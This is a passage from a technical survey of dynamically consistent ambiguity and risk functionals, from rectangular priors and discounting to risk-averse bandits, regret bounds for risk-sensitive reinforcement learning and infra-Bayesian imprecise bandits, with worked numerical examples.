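The quadratic penalty breaks this rule because of the extra factor in brackets. If Nature raises the probability of a move from 0.5 to 0.75, the penalty on any distortion after that move is 1.5 times what the rule allows. Maccheroni and colleagues accordingly find that multiplier preferences are dynamically consistent and mean–variance preferences are not. One can still apply the quadratic penalty separately at each node and compose the results, but the total will no longer be the quadratic penalty on histories.

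The mean of the worst half fails more visibly. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, two after a first move left and two after a first move right. Position X pays (2, 2 | 10, 10) and position Y pays (1, 20 | 10, 20), where the bar separates left from right. After either move, two equally likely outcomes remain, so the mean of the worst half is the lower payoff.

| Position | Value after left | Value after right | Composed value | Value of all four outcomes at once |
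|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

X is better than Y after a left move and equally good after a right move, so the agent will not regret holding X after either move. Yet in advance it prefers Y, valuing Y at 5.5 and X at 2, because the worst half of Y then combines a payoff of 1 on the left with a payoff of 10 on the right, and the 10 makes up for the 1.

For a bank, the reversal can mean a capital call. Suppose the bank holds Y and owes 5.5. Before the first move, its net position is worth exactly zero, so it needs no capital. If the first move goes left, the two remaining outcomes are −4.5 and 14.5, and the bank needs 4.5 in capital under the same rule.

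The rule allows, without penalty, every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/2. Nature can therefore make a left move certain, or choose (1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0), which makes the lower payoff certain after each move. But the rule does not allow Nature to combine the two by putting all the probability on the first outcome. By waiting, Nature can combine them without penalty, so it gains from being inconsistent.

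Composing the rule with itself removes the reversal but changes the functional. Applying "worst half" at each of two stages yields the worst quarter, which here is the single worst outcome. Over ten stages with two equally likely moves each, the agent values a plan by the worst of 1,024 histories. A supervisor who adopts the composed version has to relax the level at each stage, or the requirement will depend on how often the bank revalues its position.

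Both the entropic functional and the mean of the worst half are law-invariant, meaning that the value of a payoff depends only on its distribution under P. Of the two, only the entropic functional, whose penalty is relative entropy, is consistent on every tree. Suppose a law-invariant variational functional is consistent on every tree and always rises when a payoff improves with positive probability. On a given tree, consistency implies that payoffs outside the first move's event do not affect the ranking of payoffs inside it. If the state space is rich enough, any event can serve as the first move, because only distributions matter and changing the order in which events are revealed does not alter them. The functional then satisfies the sure-thing principle for all events, and by Strzalecki's theorem on multiplier preferences it must be an expectation or entropic. Michael Kupper and Walter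 Schachermayer published a classification of this kind in 2009. Without the requirement that such improvements always raise the value, the functional that assigns each payoff its worst possible outcome also qualifies.

Weaker requirements, several of which Acciaio and Penner (2009) survey in *Dynamic risk measures*, admit more measures. One of the mildest requires only that a supervisor not reject a position today if it is certain to be acceptable tomorrow. Föllmer and Penner show that this is equivalent to requiring that the penalty on a model never rise on average under that model. This condition does not permit backward calculation.

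### Rectangular sets of priors

In the crisp case every penalty is zero or infinite, so the rule becomes a condition on the set C of distributions. If C contains a distribution with first-move probabilities r and, for each first move x, a distribution whose conditional after x is qₓ, then C must also contain the distribution that combines r with the qₓ. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced this condition in 2003 and called it rectangularity. Maccheroni and colleagues show that it is the no-gain condition for crisp penalties. In finance such sets are called stable, and Föllmer and Penner derive that version of the condition from their theorem on penalties.

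The two priors that caused a reversal under prior-by-prior updating do not form a rectangular set. They were p₁ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and p₂ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on the states A, B and C, and the agent learned whether C had occurred. The smallest rectangular set that contains them also includes (0.1875, 0.5625, 0.25), which combines the probability of C from p₁ with the odds between A and B from p₂. If C pays 1, adding this prior lowers the advance value of the plan to bet on A from 0.7 to 0.4375. The plan to take the sure 0.4 is still worth 0.55, so the agent plans to take the sure payoff and later does so.

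The reversal is gone, but the agent's opinion has changed. The original description gave no reason to think (0.1875, 0.5625, 0.25) was plausible. The link between C and the odds of A may even have been what the agent knew.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows how much information can be lost by making the set rectangular. A third of the balls are red, and the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. In the original set, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1, but their product, the probability of red, is always 1/3. A rectangular set must let them vary independently, so the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, and the agent no longer knows that it is 1/3. The value of a bet on "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, below the 1/3 for "red or yellow", so Ellsberg's pattern disappears.

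The damage depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent will first learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, since the probability of red is fixed and the remaining probability can be split in any way. Requiring rectangularity for every possible order would be too strong. Hanany and Klibanoff note that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events on which the agent updates to avoid a collapse to expected utility.

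The smooth ambiguity model faces a similar restriction. It gives each candidate distribution a probability and averages a concave function of the expected utilities. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023) find that the model can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist only under a condition resembling rectangularity.

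### Restrict the penalty or carry the payoff

A user who wants consistent plans has two main options. One is to keep consequentialism, fix an event tree and accept only penalties that satisfy the rule on that tree. The other is to accept any penalty and carry g, as infra-Bayesian updating does.

The first takes far less computation. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions on each of ten days and sees one of two observations after each choice. Working backwards, it compares two numbers at each of the 1,023 observation histories where it has to act. Searching over complete plans would mean comparing 2¹⁰²³ plans, though concavity can make the search much easier when the agent may randomise. If the payoffs and later functionals depend only on a small current state, the backward calculation shrinks further, to one comparison per state and day. Learning algorithms for convex risk measures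 rely on this. An agent that carries g generally has no such shortcut, because to act well after one history it must know its payoffs after the others, and those depend on what it would have done there.

The second option leaves beliefs unchanged and does not require the agent to know in advance what it will observe. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, object that a theory with restricted conditioning events cannot be used to analyse people who choose or influence their own information, which is the subject of much of information economics. An agent that can decide whether to run an experiment has a different tree for each decision, and a penalty that is additive on one tree need not be additive on another. The entropic penalty is additive on every tree, but for that reason it cannot reproduce Ellsberg's choices on the three-colour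 urn when it allows all models.

Learning makes g matter again, even if every hypothesis is recursive. A mixture of recursive functionals is usually not recursive, because the observation changes the weights of the hypotheses in a way that can depend on the payoffs in the excluded states. An agent that is still choosing among hypotheses therefore has to remember what its plan pays in those states, so composition is better suited to an agent that already knows how its uncertainty unfolds.

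A model can also keep both consequentialism and an arbitrary penalty if it accepts dynamic inconsistency. In Siniscalchi's 2011 model, the agent updates prior by prior, foresees what its later selves will do, and treats their choices as constraints. Information can then make the agent worse off. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, shows for a wide class of convex preferences that a person never prefers less information if and only if every choice they would endorse after learning an event is one they also endorse beforehand. Ellsberg's choices, combined with consequentialism, violate this condition. Galanis also shows that a person who makes such choices may still prefer some mixture of more and less information to less information alone, which is a weaker property.

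Gul and Pesendorfer instead give up the idea that a payoff has one value regardless of how the agent learns it. Their agent always works backwards, on any partition of the states, and ignores payoffs outside the observed event. But the value obtained in stages can differ from the value obtained in one step. Their functionals are the crisp ones that can be written as an average of minima over groups of states. In the urn, red forms one group with weight 1/3, and black and yellow form another with weight 2/3. When an observation splits a group, their rule divides its weight according to the number of states on each side. If the ball is not yellow, red keeps its weight of 1/3 and black gets half of 2/3, so the two colours become equally likely.

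| Bet, paying 1 | Original set, in one step | Rectangular set | Gul and Pesendorfer, in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the last two columns the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule it is then indifferent between red and black, whether or not yellow pays. The rule therefore reproduces the choices of Ellsberg's subjects when the agent learns the colour in one step, as in the experiment he described, but not when someone announces the result in two parts. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question. As a design for an agent, the rule has the drawback that whoever controls the order of announcements also controls the values. The number of states on each side matters too, so describing one colour as two shades could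 change the result.

### Sure payoffs have to pass through later stages

Composition also requires each later functional to return constants unchanged. If the payoff depends only on x, it is a sure amount c after the first move, and the later functional should return c. If it does so for every x and every c, the composed functional agrees with h₀ on payoffs that depend only on x, and Appel and Kosoy say that the product projects back to its first factor.

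The requirement that hₓ(c) = c for every real c means that hₓ is cash additive, by the test on sure payoffs. This requirement is also necessary for projection to work for every h₀, because h₀ could be concentrated on any single x. The first-stage functional h₀ need not be cash additive.

A later functional that misvalues sure payoffs can distort unrelated decisions. After the update in which C paid 0.5, the sure payoff 0.4 had a value of 0.522. If such a functional governed the second stage, an agent guaranteed 0.4 after the first move would value it at 0.522 only because an irrelevant observation was still to come. More irrelevant stages could move the value further. This is also why Appel and Kosoy assume cash additivity when they compose infinitely many stages.

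For the same reason, when a regulator applies a cash-subadditive risk measure in stages, the modeller has to match the discount at each step to the length of the step. Otherwise, weekly revaluation discounts a sure payment more than monthly revaluation does, because it applies the discount more often.

### Discounting

An agent with a long future usually weights utility received t periods from now by βᵗ, for some discount factor β below 1. A recursive agent would like to compute its value from tomorrow's value V by a simple formula:

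value today = utility today + β h(V).

Deriving the recursion from total discounted utility takes two steps. Utility already received is a constant, so cash additivity lets us take it outside h. We can take the factor β outside only if h(βV) = βh(V), which is homogeneity, and a functional that is both cash-additive and homogeneous is crisp.

The entropic functional does not have the second property. For f = (0, 1), equally likely outcomes and θ = 1, h(f/2) = 0.2191 but h(f)/2 = 0.1899. Halving the stakes more than halves the amount deducted for uncertainty, so the result depends on whether the agent discounts before or after it allows for uncertainty.

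A non-crisp agent can still discount consistently in two ways. One is to adopt the formula above as its definition and use the same h every period. The no-gain condition then holds with later penalties discounted. In the entropic case, the total penalty is a discounted sum of one-period relative entropies, so it no longer equals the relative entropy of the whole history.

The alternative keeps relative entropy on whole histories and applies the entropic functional once, to total discounted utility. Maccheroni and colleagues show that this is also consistent, but the penalty on a given model, measured in the utility of date t, must grow in proportion to β⁻ᵗ. The agent's θ in current units therefore shrinks in proportion to βᵗ. With β = 0.95, a θ of 1 falls to 0.046 after sixty periods. A bet that pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin is worth 0.380 at the start and 0.494, in current units, after sixty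 periods. An agent that reset its θ to 1 every period while still penalising whole histories would contradict its earlier plans.

The agent loses its caution as time passes because it fixed its attitude in units of utility at date 0, and later stakes are small in those units. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to use the other construction or a crisp functional.

In finance, the discount factor may also be uncertain. Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner (2010), in *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows*, use risk measures that depend on when money arrives as well as how much. The penalties apply to probability measures on scenarios and dates together, so one representation covers uncertainty about both the model and discounting.

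### Wanting to know early

If the agent uses the same non-crisp h every period, the value of a payoff can also depend on when the agent learns it, even if it cannot act on the information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the payoff f in period 2 is 0 or 1. If the coin is tossed in period 1, the value in period 1 is β times the known payoff, and the value today is βh(βf). If it is tossed in period 2, the value in period 1 is βh(f) for certain, and the value today is β²h(f).

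Concavity and h(0) = 0 imply h(βf) ≥ βh(f), so the agent never prefers the late toss. If the agent is indifferent for every f, then h(βf) = βh(f) for every f, and by concavity h is homogeneous and hence crisp.

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (Strzalecki, 2013) proves this for a much larger class. Among all uncertainty-averse preferences with unbounded utility, ordinary discounting and the same functional every period, only those that take the worst case over a set of priors are indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. Every concave functional gives at least a weak preference for learning early.

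Strzalecki also compares two streams of payoffs. In one, a new coin toss decides the payoff each period. In the other, a single toss decides all of them, which economists call long-run risk. Discounted expected utility and a worst case over priors both give the two streams the same value. Other concave functionals that always rise when a sure payoff is added give the stream with separate tosses a higher value, because the single toss concentrates more utility on one event.

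The following values are for β = 1/2. In the last two columns, the agent receives 0 or 1 in each of periods 1 and 2.

| Functional | Payoff in period 2, early toss | Payoff in period 2, late toss | Separate tosses | One toss for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, tails between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.2250 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 every period | 0.1095 | 0.0950 | 0.2849 | 0.2459 |
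| Entropic on total discounted utility | 0.1172 | 0.1172 | 0.3363 | 0.3063 |

The agent in the last row is indifferent to the date of the toss, although its infradistribution is not crisp. This does not contradict Strzalecki's theorem, because the agent's θ changes from one period to the next. It shows that the taste for early news comes from combining a fixed penalty with discounting, not from ambiguity aversion alone. The agent is still averse to long-run risk, because the single toss still produces larger swings in total utility.

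These effects complicate applied work. Some economists explain asset prices by a preference for early resolution and aversion to long-run risk, while others explain the same prices by ambiguity aversion. Strzalecki points out that with a non-crisp functional, raising ambiguity aversion also changes attitudes to timing. One can rewrite multiplier preferences using an ordinary expectation and a nonlinear way of combining today's utility with tomorrow's value, so one cannot tell from choices among such consumption plans which description is right.

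Because it prefers early news, the agent in the second row would give up as much as 0.0145 of utility today to have the toss happen earlier, even though the result cannot affect its actions. A designer who considers this wasteful can use a crisp functional or let θ decline with the discount factor.

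## Learning to act under a convex risk measure

An agent can compute the value of a plan only if it knows the reference distribution, and a learner has to learn it by trying actions and observing the results. In the simplest version, the multi-armed bandit, the learner picks one of several arms in each round and receives a random reward from that arm's unknown, fixed distribution. The learner's regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference in value between the best arm and the arm it picked. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round tends to zero.

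### What the functional is applied to

For a learner who cares about expected reward, the best arm is the one with the highest mean. A learner who uses a functional h must also decide which quantity to apply it to. Suppose one arm pays a sure 0.4 and the other pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After n rounds on the same arm, the values are:

| Rounds n | Total, sure arm | Total, risky arm, entropic with θ = 1 | Total, risky arm, mean of the worst half | Average, risky arm, entropic with θ = 1 |
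|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.3799 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.760 | 0.500 | 0.4381 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.799 | 3.770 | 0.4875 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 6.078 | 6.429 | 0.4922 |
| 100 | 40 | 37.99 | 46.02 | 0.4988 |

The entropic value of a sum of independent draws is the sum of their entropic values, so the sure arm's total is worth more however long the learner plays. The mean of the worst half is not additive. Good and bad draws partly cancel, and from the sixteenth round on the risky total is worth more. If the learner applies the entropic functional to its average reward over n rounds, the risky arm is worth more after only two rounds. Dividing the rewards by n has the same effect as dividing θ by n, so the learner becomes indifferent to risk over a long run.

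Much of the bandit literature applies the functional to a single draw from each arm and adds up the gaps between the best arm and the arms chosen. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, apply mean-variance to the whole sequence of rewards. Exploration then adds risk, because switching between an arm that always gives 0.4 and one that always gives 0.6 makes the rewards vary. They prove that worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as n^(2/3), compared with √n for expected reward. After a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, up to constant factors.

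### Exploring a bandit

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) adapts the standard algorithm for expected rewards, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), to risk measures. Written for h, where higher is better, the adapted algorithm works as follows:

1. Play every arm once.
2. For each arm, apply h to the rewards observed so far, treating them as equally likely outcomes.
3. Add a bonus proportional to √(ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has played that arm.
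4. Play the arm with the highest sum, record the reward and return to step 2.

The bonus has to cover the error in step 2, which requires h to be Lipschitz in the reward distribution. The definition of an infradistribution has a different Lipschitz condition, in which the payoffs change and the probabilities stay fixed. The Lipschitz constant for the reward distribution is the largest factor D by which the worst-case model can multiply a probability. If moving rewards a distance d on average turns one distribution into another, their values under h differ by at most Dd. D is 2 for the mean of the worst half and at most e^(θM) for the entropic functional with rewards between 0 and M.

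If the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the regret bound has the same form as for UCB. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, divided by the gap between the arms, but the gap is measured by h. This can make learning much slower. In the example, the expected rewards differ by 0.1, and the standard error of the risky arm's mean falls to that level after 25 draws. The entropic values differ by only 0.0201, and the standard error of the risky arm's estimated entropic value takes about 530 draws to fall that far. If the risky arm pays a reward of 1 on 55 of its first 100 draws, which would not be unusual, its estimated entropic value is 0.427 and it wrongly appears to be the better arm.

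Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. The learner draws parameters for each arm from its posterior distribution and plays the arm that would be best if they were true. *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits* (Ang, Lim and Chang, 2021) proves regret bounds for this approach when rewards are normally distributed, in which case an arm's entropic value is its mean minus θ/2 times its variance.

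### One value for the whole episode, or one at each step

In reinforcement learning, actions affect the learner's later situation as well as its reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the learner sees a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state whose distribution depends on s and a but not on anything earlier. An episode lasts T steps, and the learner plays K episodes. A policy specifies an action for each state and step. Regret is now the difference in value between the best policy and the policy the learner used, summed over the episodes.

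A static objective applies h once, to the total reward of the episode, while a nested objective applies a functional at every step, as in recursive composition. The two can have different optimal actions. For example, suppose an episode begins with a reward of 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. After either reward, the learner reaches the same state, where it chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability.

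Under the static objective, the mean of the worst half is highest if the learner gambles after a 0 and takes the sure payoff after a 2. The totals are then 0, 3, 3 and 3, each with probability 1/4, so the plan is worth 1.5. Every other deterministic plan is worth 1. The best action therefore depends on the first reward, which the state does not record.

The remedy is to enlarge the state. The mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes equals

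max over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[max(ν − R, 0)] },

where R is the total reward and ν is a target. For a fixed target, the learner only has to minimise the expected shortfall below it. This is an ordinary decision process once the state includes the amount still needed. In the example the best target is 3. After a 0 the learner still needs 3, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1.5 while the sure payoff leaves 2. After a 2 it needs only 1, which the sure payoff provides. The learner solves the problem for each target and keeps the best result. *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011) proves this reduction for discounted costs over finite and infinite horizons.

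Another method enlarges the state with the tail level α instead of a target. As Feinberg and Ding (2022) explain in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, researchers used this method for years to compute the optimal static value before it became clear that the calculation gives only a lower bound on the minimal risk. (CVaR, conditional value at risk, is another name for expected shortfall.)

With the nested objective, the original state is enough. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, developed this approach, which leads to the risk-averse Bellman equation

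V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + h_{s,a}(V_{t+1}) }.

Here V_t(s) is the best value obtainable from state s at step t, and h_{s,a} is the functional whose reference distribution is the distribution of the next state. In the example, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so a learner working backwards takes the sure 1 in both cases, and its plan is worth 1. The static plan is worth more under the static criterion, but only because it commits the learner to gambling after a bad start.

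The two objectives are the same for the entropic functional without discounting, so a learner can use the total reward and still work backwards in the original state space.

Randomising can also help under some nested objectives. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows that a randomised policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one. This cannot happen with the entropic functional or the mean of the worst half, because under either, a random choice between two actions is never worth more than the better action.

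### A reinforcement-learning algorithm

The algorithm UCBVI-DRM, from Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, applies the bandit idea to the risk-averse Bellman equation. It assumes finitely many states and actions. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities for each state, action and step by the frequencies it has seen so far.
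2. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it gives each action in each state a score, which is the reward, plus h applied to the estimated distribution of next-state values, plus a bonus.
3. It sets the value of each state to the highest score among the actions there.

It then plays the episode, choosing the action with the highest score at each step, and updates the frequencies.

The bonus is B√(ι/(2n)), where n is the number of visits to that state and action at that step, and ι is a logarithmic term that sets the confidence level. The constant B limits how far the value can change when the cumulative distribution function of the next-state values changes by a given amount. If the remaining reward is at most M, then B is M for expected reward, M/α for the mean of the worst fraction α, and (e^(θM) − 1)/θ for the entropic functional. With ι = 10, the number of visits needed before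 the bonus falls to a tenth of M is:

| Largest remaining reward M | Expected reward | Mean of the worst half | Entropic, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,476 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,000 | 434,613 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |

Liang and Luo tested UCBVI-DRM on a small problem with five actions and five steps. Four of the actions lead with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The fifth leads to a state with reward 0.4, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the state with reward 0. The objective was the nested mean of the worst 5 percent, under which the fifth action is best. Over 10,000 episodes, the regret of UCBVI-DRM grew ever more slowly, while the regret of a learner maximising expected reward and of an entropic learner grew in proportion to the number of episodes.

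The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the other two learners had different objectives. The experiment does show that the algorithm can work even when its regret bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With these settings, the bound is about 120 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, but regret over 10,000 episodes of five steps cannot exceed 50,000.

### How regret grows with the horizon

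Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret bounds for the entropic functional with unknown transitions. Their upper bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as for expected reward, but it also has a factor exponential in θT². They proved that some exponential dependence on θ and T is unavoidable for any algorithm with square-root regret. Entropic values lie between 0 and T, as expected rewards do, so this dependence is not due to a difference in units.

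A single risky choice shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a policy gives a reward of 10 per episode, or 0 if the episode fails. With θ = 1, a failure probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, lowers the policy's value from 10 to 9.31. A learner that picks this policy over a sure 9.7 loses 0.39 per episode, but it would typically need thousands of episodes to see one failure. If the reward is 20 instead of 10, a failure probability of e⁻²⁰, about 1 in 485 million, lowers the value by the same amount.

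The square in the exponent of the upper bound was avoidable. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced it to the way the earlier analysis passed errors backwards. An error in the next state's value could grow by a factor of e^(θT) at each step, which gives e^(θT²) over T steps. They work instead with exponentials of the values. For a risk-averse learner, the Bellman equation for a policy's action value Q_t(s, a) becomes

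exp(−θQ_t(s, a)) = E[exp(−θ(r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)))],

where s′ is the next state. The right-hand side is an ordinary expectation, which the learner can estimate by a sample average. Each reward is at most 1, so in this form a single step changes the scale by a factor of at most e^θ, and T steps by at most e^(θT). Their algorithm also uses a smaller bonus at later steps, where less reward remains. The resulting regret is at most of the order of

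[(e^(θT) − 1)/(θT)] · √(T⁴S²AK),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and logarithms are omitted.

With θ = 1 and T = 10, this removes a factor of e¹⁰⁰ and leaves one of about 2,200. This is a large theoretical improvement, but the guarantee is still weak. For three states and five actions, the bound falls below the largest possible regret, 10K, only after about 22 billion episodes.

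Reducing θ shrinks the exponential factor in the bound, but it also makes the agent less cautious. For example, T = 10 independent draws of 0 or 1 have an expected total of 5. The entropic functional values the total at 3.80 with θ = 1, 4.875 with θ = 1/T and 4.988 with θ = 1/T². The earlier bound needed θ to be about 1/T² to avoid its exponential factor, which Fei and colleagues said would defeat the purpose of being risk-sensitive. The newer bound only needs θ to be about 1/T.

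Liang and Luo's result covers nested objectives in general, provided the functional at each step is Lipschitz in the distribution. Let B_t be the constant in the bonus at step t, and let D_t be the largest factor by which the worst-case model can multiply a transition probability there. Regret is then at most of the order of

(Σ_t B_t · D₁ ⋯ D_{t−1}) · √(S²AK).

For expected reward every D_t is 1, and the bound is T²√(S²AK). For the entropic functional the product of the D_t grows roughly like e^(θT²/2), so the general bound loses much of the improvement from the exponential equation. For the nested mean of the worst fraction α, the bound grows with 1/α^T, while an earlier bound by Du, Wang and Huang (2023) grows only with the square root of that factor. With α = 1/2 and T = 10, the factors are 1,024 and 32. Liang and Luo also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound in the number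 of actions and episodes, but the two still differ by factors of √S and the product of the D_t.

The same product explains why the nested mean of the worst half is harder to learn than the static one. The static version is applied once, to the total reward, so it can at most double the probability of any history, while the nested version can multiply it by 1,024. The static objective therefore needs less data, but planning for it is harder because it requires the enlarged state.

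If the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin, regret can grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes instead of its square root. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) proves bounds of this kind for the entropic functional, and Liang and Luo prove them for Lipschitz nested objectives.

### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

In a large state space, the learner may never visit the same state twice, so it may have only one observed transition from each state. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of an expectation but not of a risk value. For a fair draw of 0 or 1, applying the entropic functional to one observation returns the observation itself, which averages 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.3799. With two observations, the average is 0.440, which is still too high.

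*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) avoids the bias by changing the objective. It defines the risk of a transition by drawing N possible next states, applying a coherent risk measure to that sample, and averaging the result over all such samples. One sample of size N then gives an unbiased estimate. In terms of payoffs, the simplest version with N = 2 is the expected value of the worse of two draws, which is 0.25 for the fair draw. The method needs a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state and action.

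To generalise across states, they assume that the risk of every transition is a weighted average of d unknown risk measures, with weights that the learner can calculate from known features of the state and action. Their regret bound is of order d^(3/2) · T · N^(T−1) · √K, which no longer depends on the number of states but is still exponential in the horizon. The exponential factor again reflects the worst-case model, since taking the worst of N draws can multiply a transition probability by up to N.

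Other recent papers study different versions of the learning problem. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) studies regret for expected shortfall, and *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies how much data is needed to find a good policy under the entropic functional. Two papers study discounted rewards with the entropic functional applied at each step. The learner has a simulator in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and only a fixed data set in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026).

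### Risk as a penalised choice of transitions

Robust decision processes address a different concern, that the transition probabilities may be wrong. The agent looks for a policy that does well under the worst model in some set. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) replace the set with a penalty function, so that nature may choose any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty for departing from the reference. They prove that this problem has the same values and optimal policies as a risk-sensitive problem whose functional has that penalty.

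The equivalence follows from putting the dual formula for h into the Bellman equation. With a discount factor γ,

V(s) = max over a of min over q of { r(s, a) + γ(E_q[V] + α_{s,a}(q)) },

where q is a distribution over next states and α_{s,a}(q) is its penalty. Read from the inside, the minimum is h_{s,a}(V), and the equation is the risk-averse one. Read as a whole, it describes a game against nature. With the entropic functional, nature pays relative entropy divided by θ, and with a hard set of models the game is the ordinary robust problem.

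According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust decision processes, Osogami had already explored an equivalence for exponential utility in 2012. In several earlier results for nested risk measures, nature's options depended on the agent's policy, unlike in standard robust problems. Zhang and colleagues remove this dependence by changing the objective. They compute the risk of each action separately, then take an ordinary average over the agent's random choice of action. The change makes no difference for deterministic policies.

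The choice of objective does matter for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small changes in its action probabilities. With Ruszczyński's objective, these methods may stop at a suboptimal policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with their objective, exact gradients lead to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. Estimating the gradients is harder than usual because they depend on how often each state would be visited under the worst-case model, while the learner's data come from the real environment. For the entropic case, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a different algorithm, which learns from a fixed data set without estimating the transition probabilities.

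Coache and Jaimungal (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, use the dual formula in a method for general convex risk measures. One neural network estimates the nested value of the current policy while another adjusts the policy using gradients that account for the worst-case reweighting. They apply the method to statistical arbitrage, hedging financial options and steering a robot around obstacles. It handles continuous states and actions but has no regret bound.

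Nature's choices in this game are only a way of computing the value. The real environment draws from a fixed distribution, so the learner faces no opponent who can respond to its actions.

### Rare outcomes dominate the estimates

The dual formula also shows why these methods can fail with realistic amounts of data. In the earlier example, an episode pays 10, or 0 if it fails. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and θ = 1, the episode's value is 8.84. The worst-case model gives failure a probability of 69 percent, so most of the weight falls on an outcome that the learner hardly ever sees.

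After 1,000 episodes, there is a 90 percent chance that the learner has seen no failures and estimates the value at 10. If it has seen exactly one, it estimates 6.86. No data set of this size gives an estimate near the true value, and the most likely error is an overestimate. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) attributes the exponential factor in its error bound to the same cause. The entropic value depends on the expectation of an exponential, and that exponential can vary by a factor of e^(θM) if the learner knows only the range of the payoff.

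A bonus large enough to cover the unseen failure keeps the learner exploring for an impractically long time. Developers can shrink the bonus, but then the guarantee no longer holds. The bonus also encourages the learner to try the actions whose risks it knows least about, which is a concern when the system is supposed to be cautious. Low regret does not rule out serious failures during training, because regret is calculated from the values of the policies the learner used, not from what happened in each episode.

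A user can reduce the problem by setting θ in proportion to the stakes of a whole episode, or by using the static mean of a worst fraction of outcomes, which limits the weight a rare outcome can get. A simulator also helps, because it can produce failures more often than they really occur, and the user can then reweight them to match their true frequency. This works only for failures the simulator's designers thought to include.

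## Learning when the hypothesis only limits what nature may do

Suppose someone refills the three-colour urn before every draw. The share of red balls is always the same, but the person can split the rest between black and yellow in any way, and can base the split on earlier bets and draws. In each round, a learner bets, sees the colour of the ball and collects the payoff. The learner cannot estimate the probability of black, because that probability is not fixed, but it can learn the share of red balls, which is enough to find out which bets are safe.

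Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies problems of this kind. A hypothesis assigns each arm x a closed convex set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks any distribution in H(x), and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
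3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function r of the arm and the outcome.

Each arm guarantees the expected reward

v(x) = min over p in H(x) of E_p[r(x, ·)],

and V is the highest guarantee of any arm. The infra-Bayesian regret after n rounds is nV minus the learner's expected total reward, for the choices by nature that make this difference largest.

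If a third of the balls are red, a bet that pays 1 on "black or yellow" guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. A bet that pays 1.5 on black guarantees nothing. If the person filling the urn leaves out the yellow balls every time, the second bet would earn 1 per round on average. A learner that always makes the first bet still has no regret, because the hypothesis allows an urn without black balls.

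### What the learner competes with

| | Convex risk measure | Infra-Bayesian hypothesis | Adversarial bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Each arm's distribution | Each arm's set of allowed distributions | Nothing |
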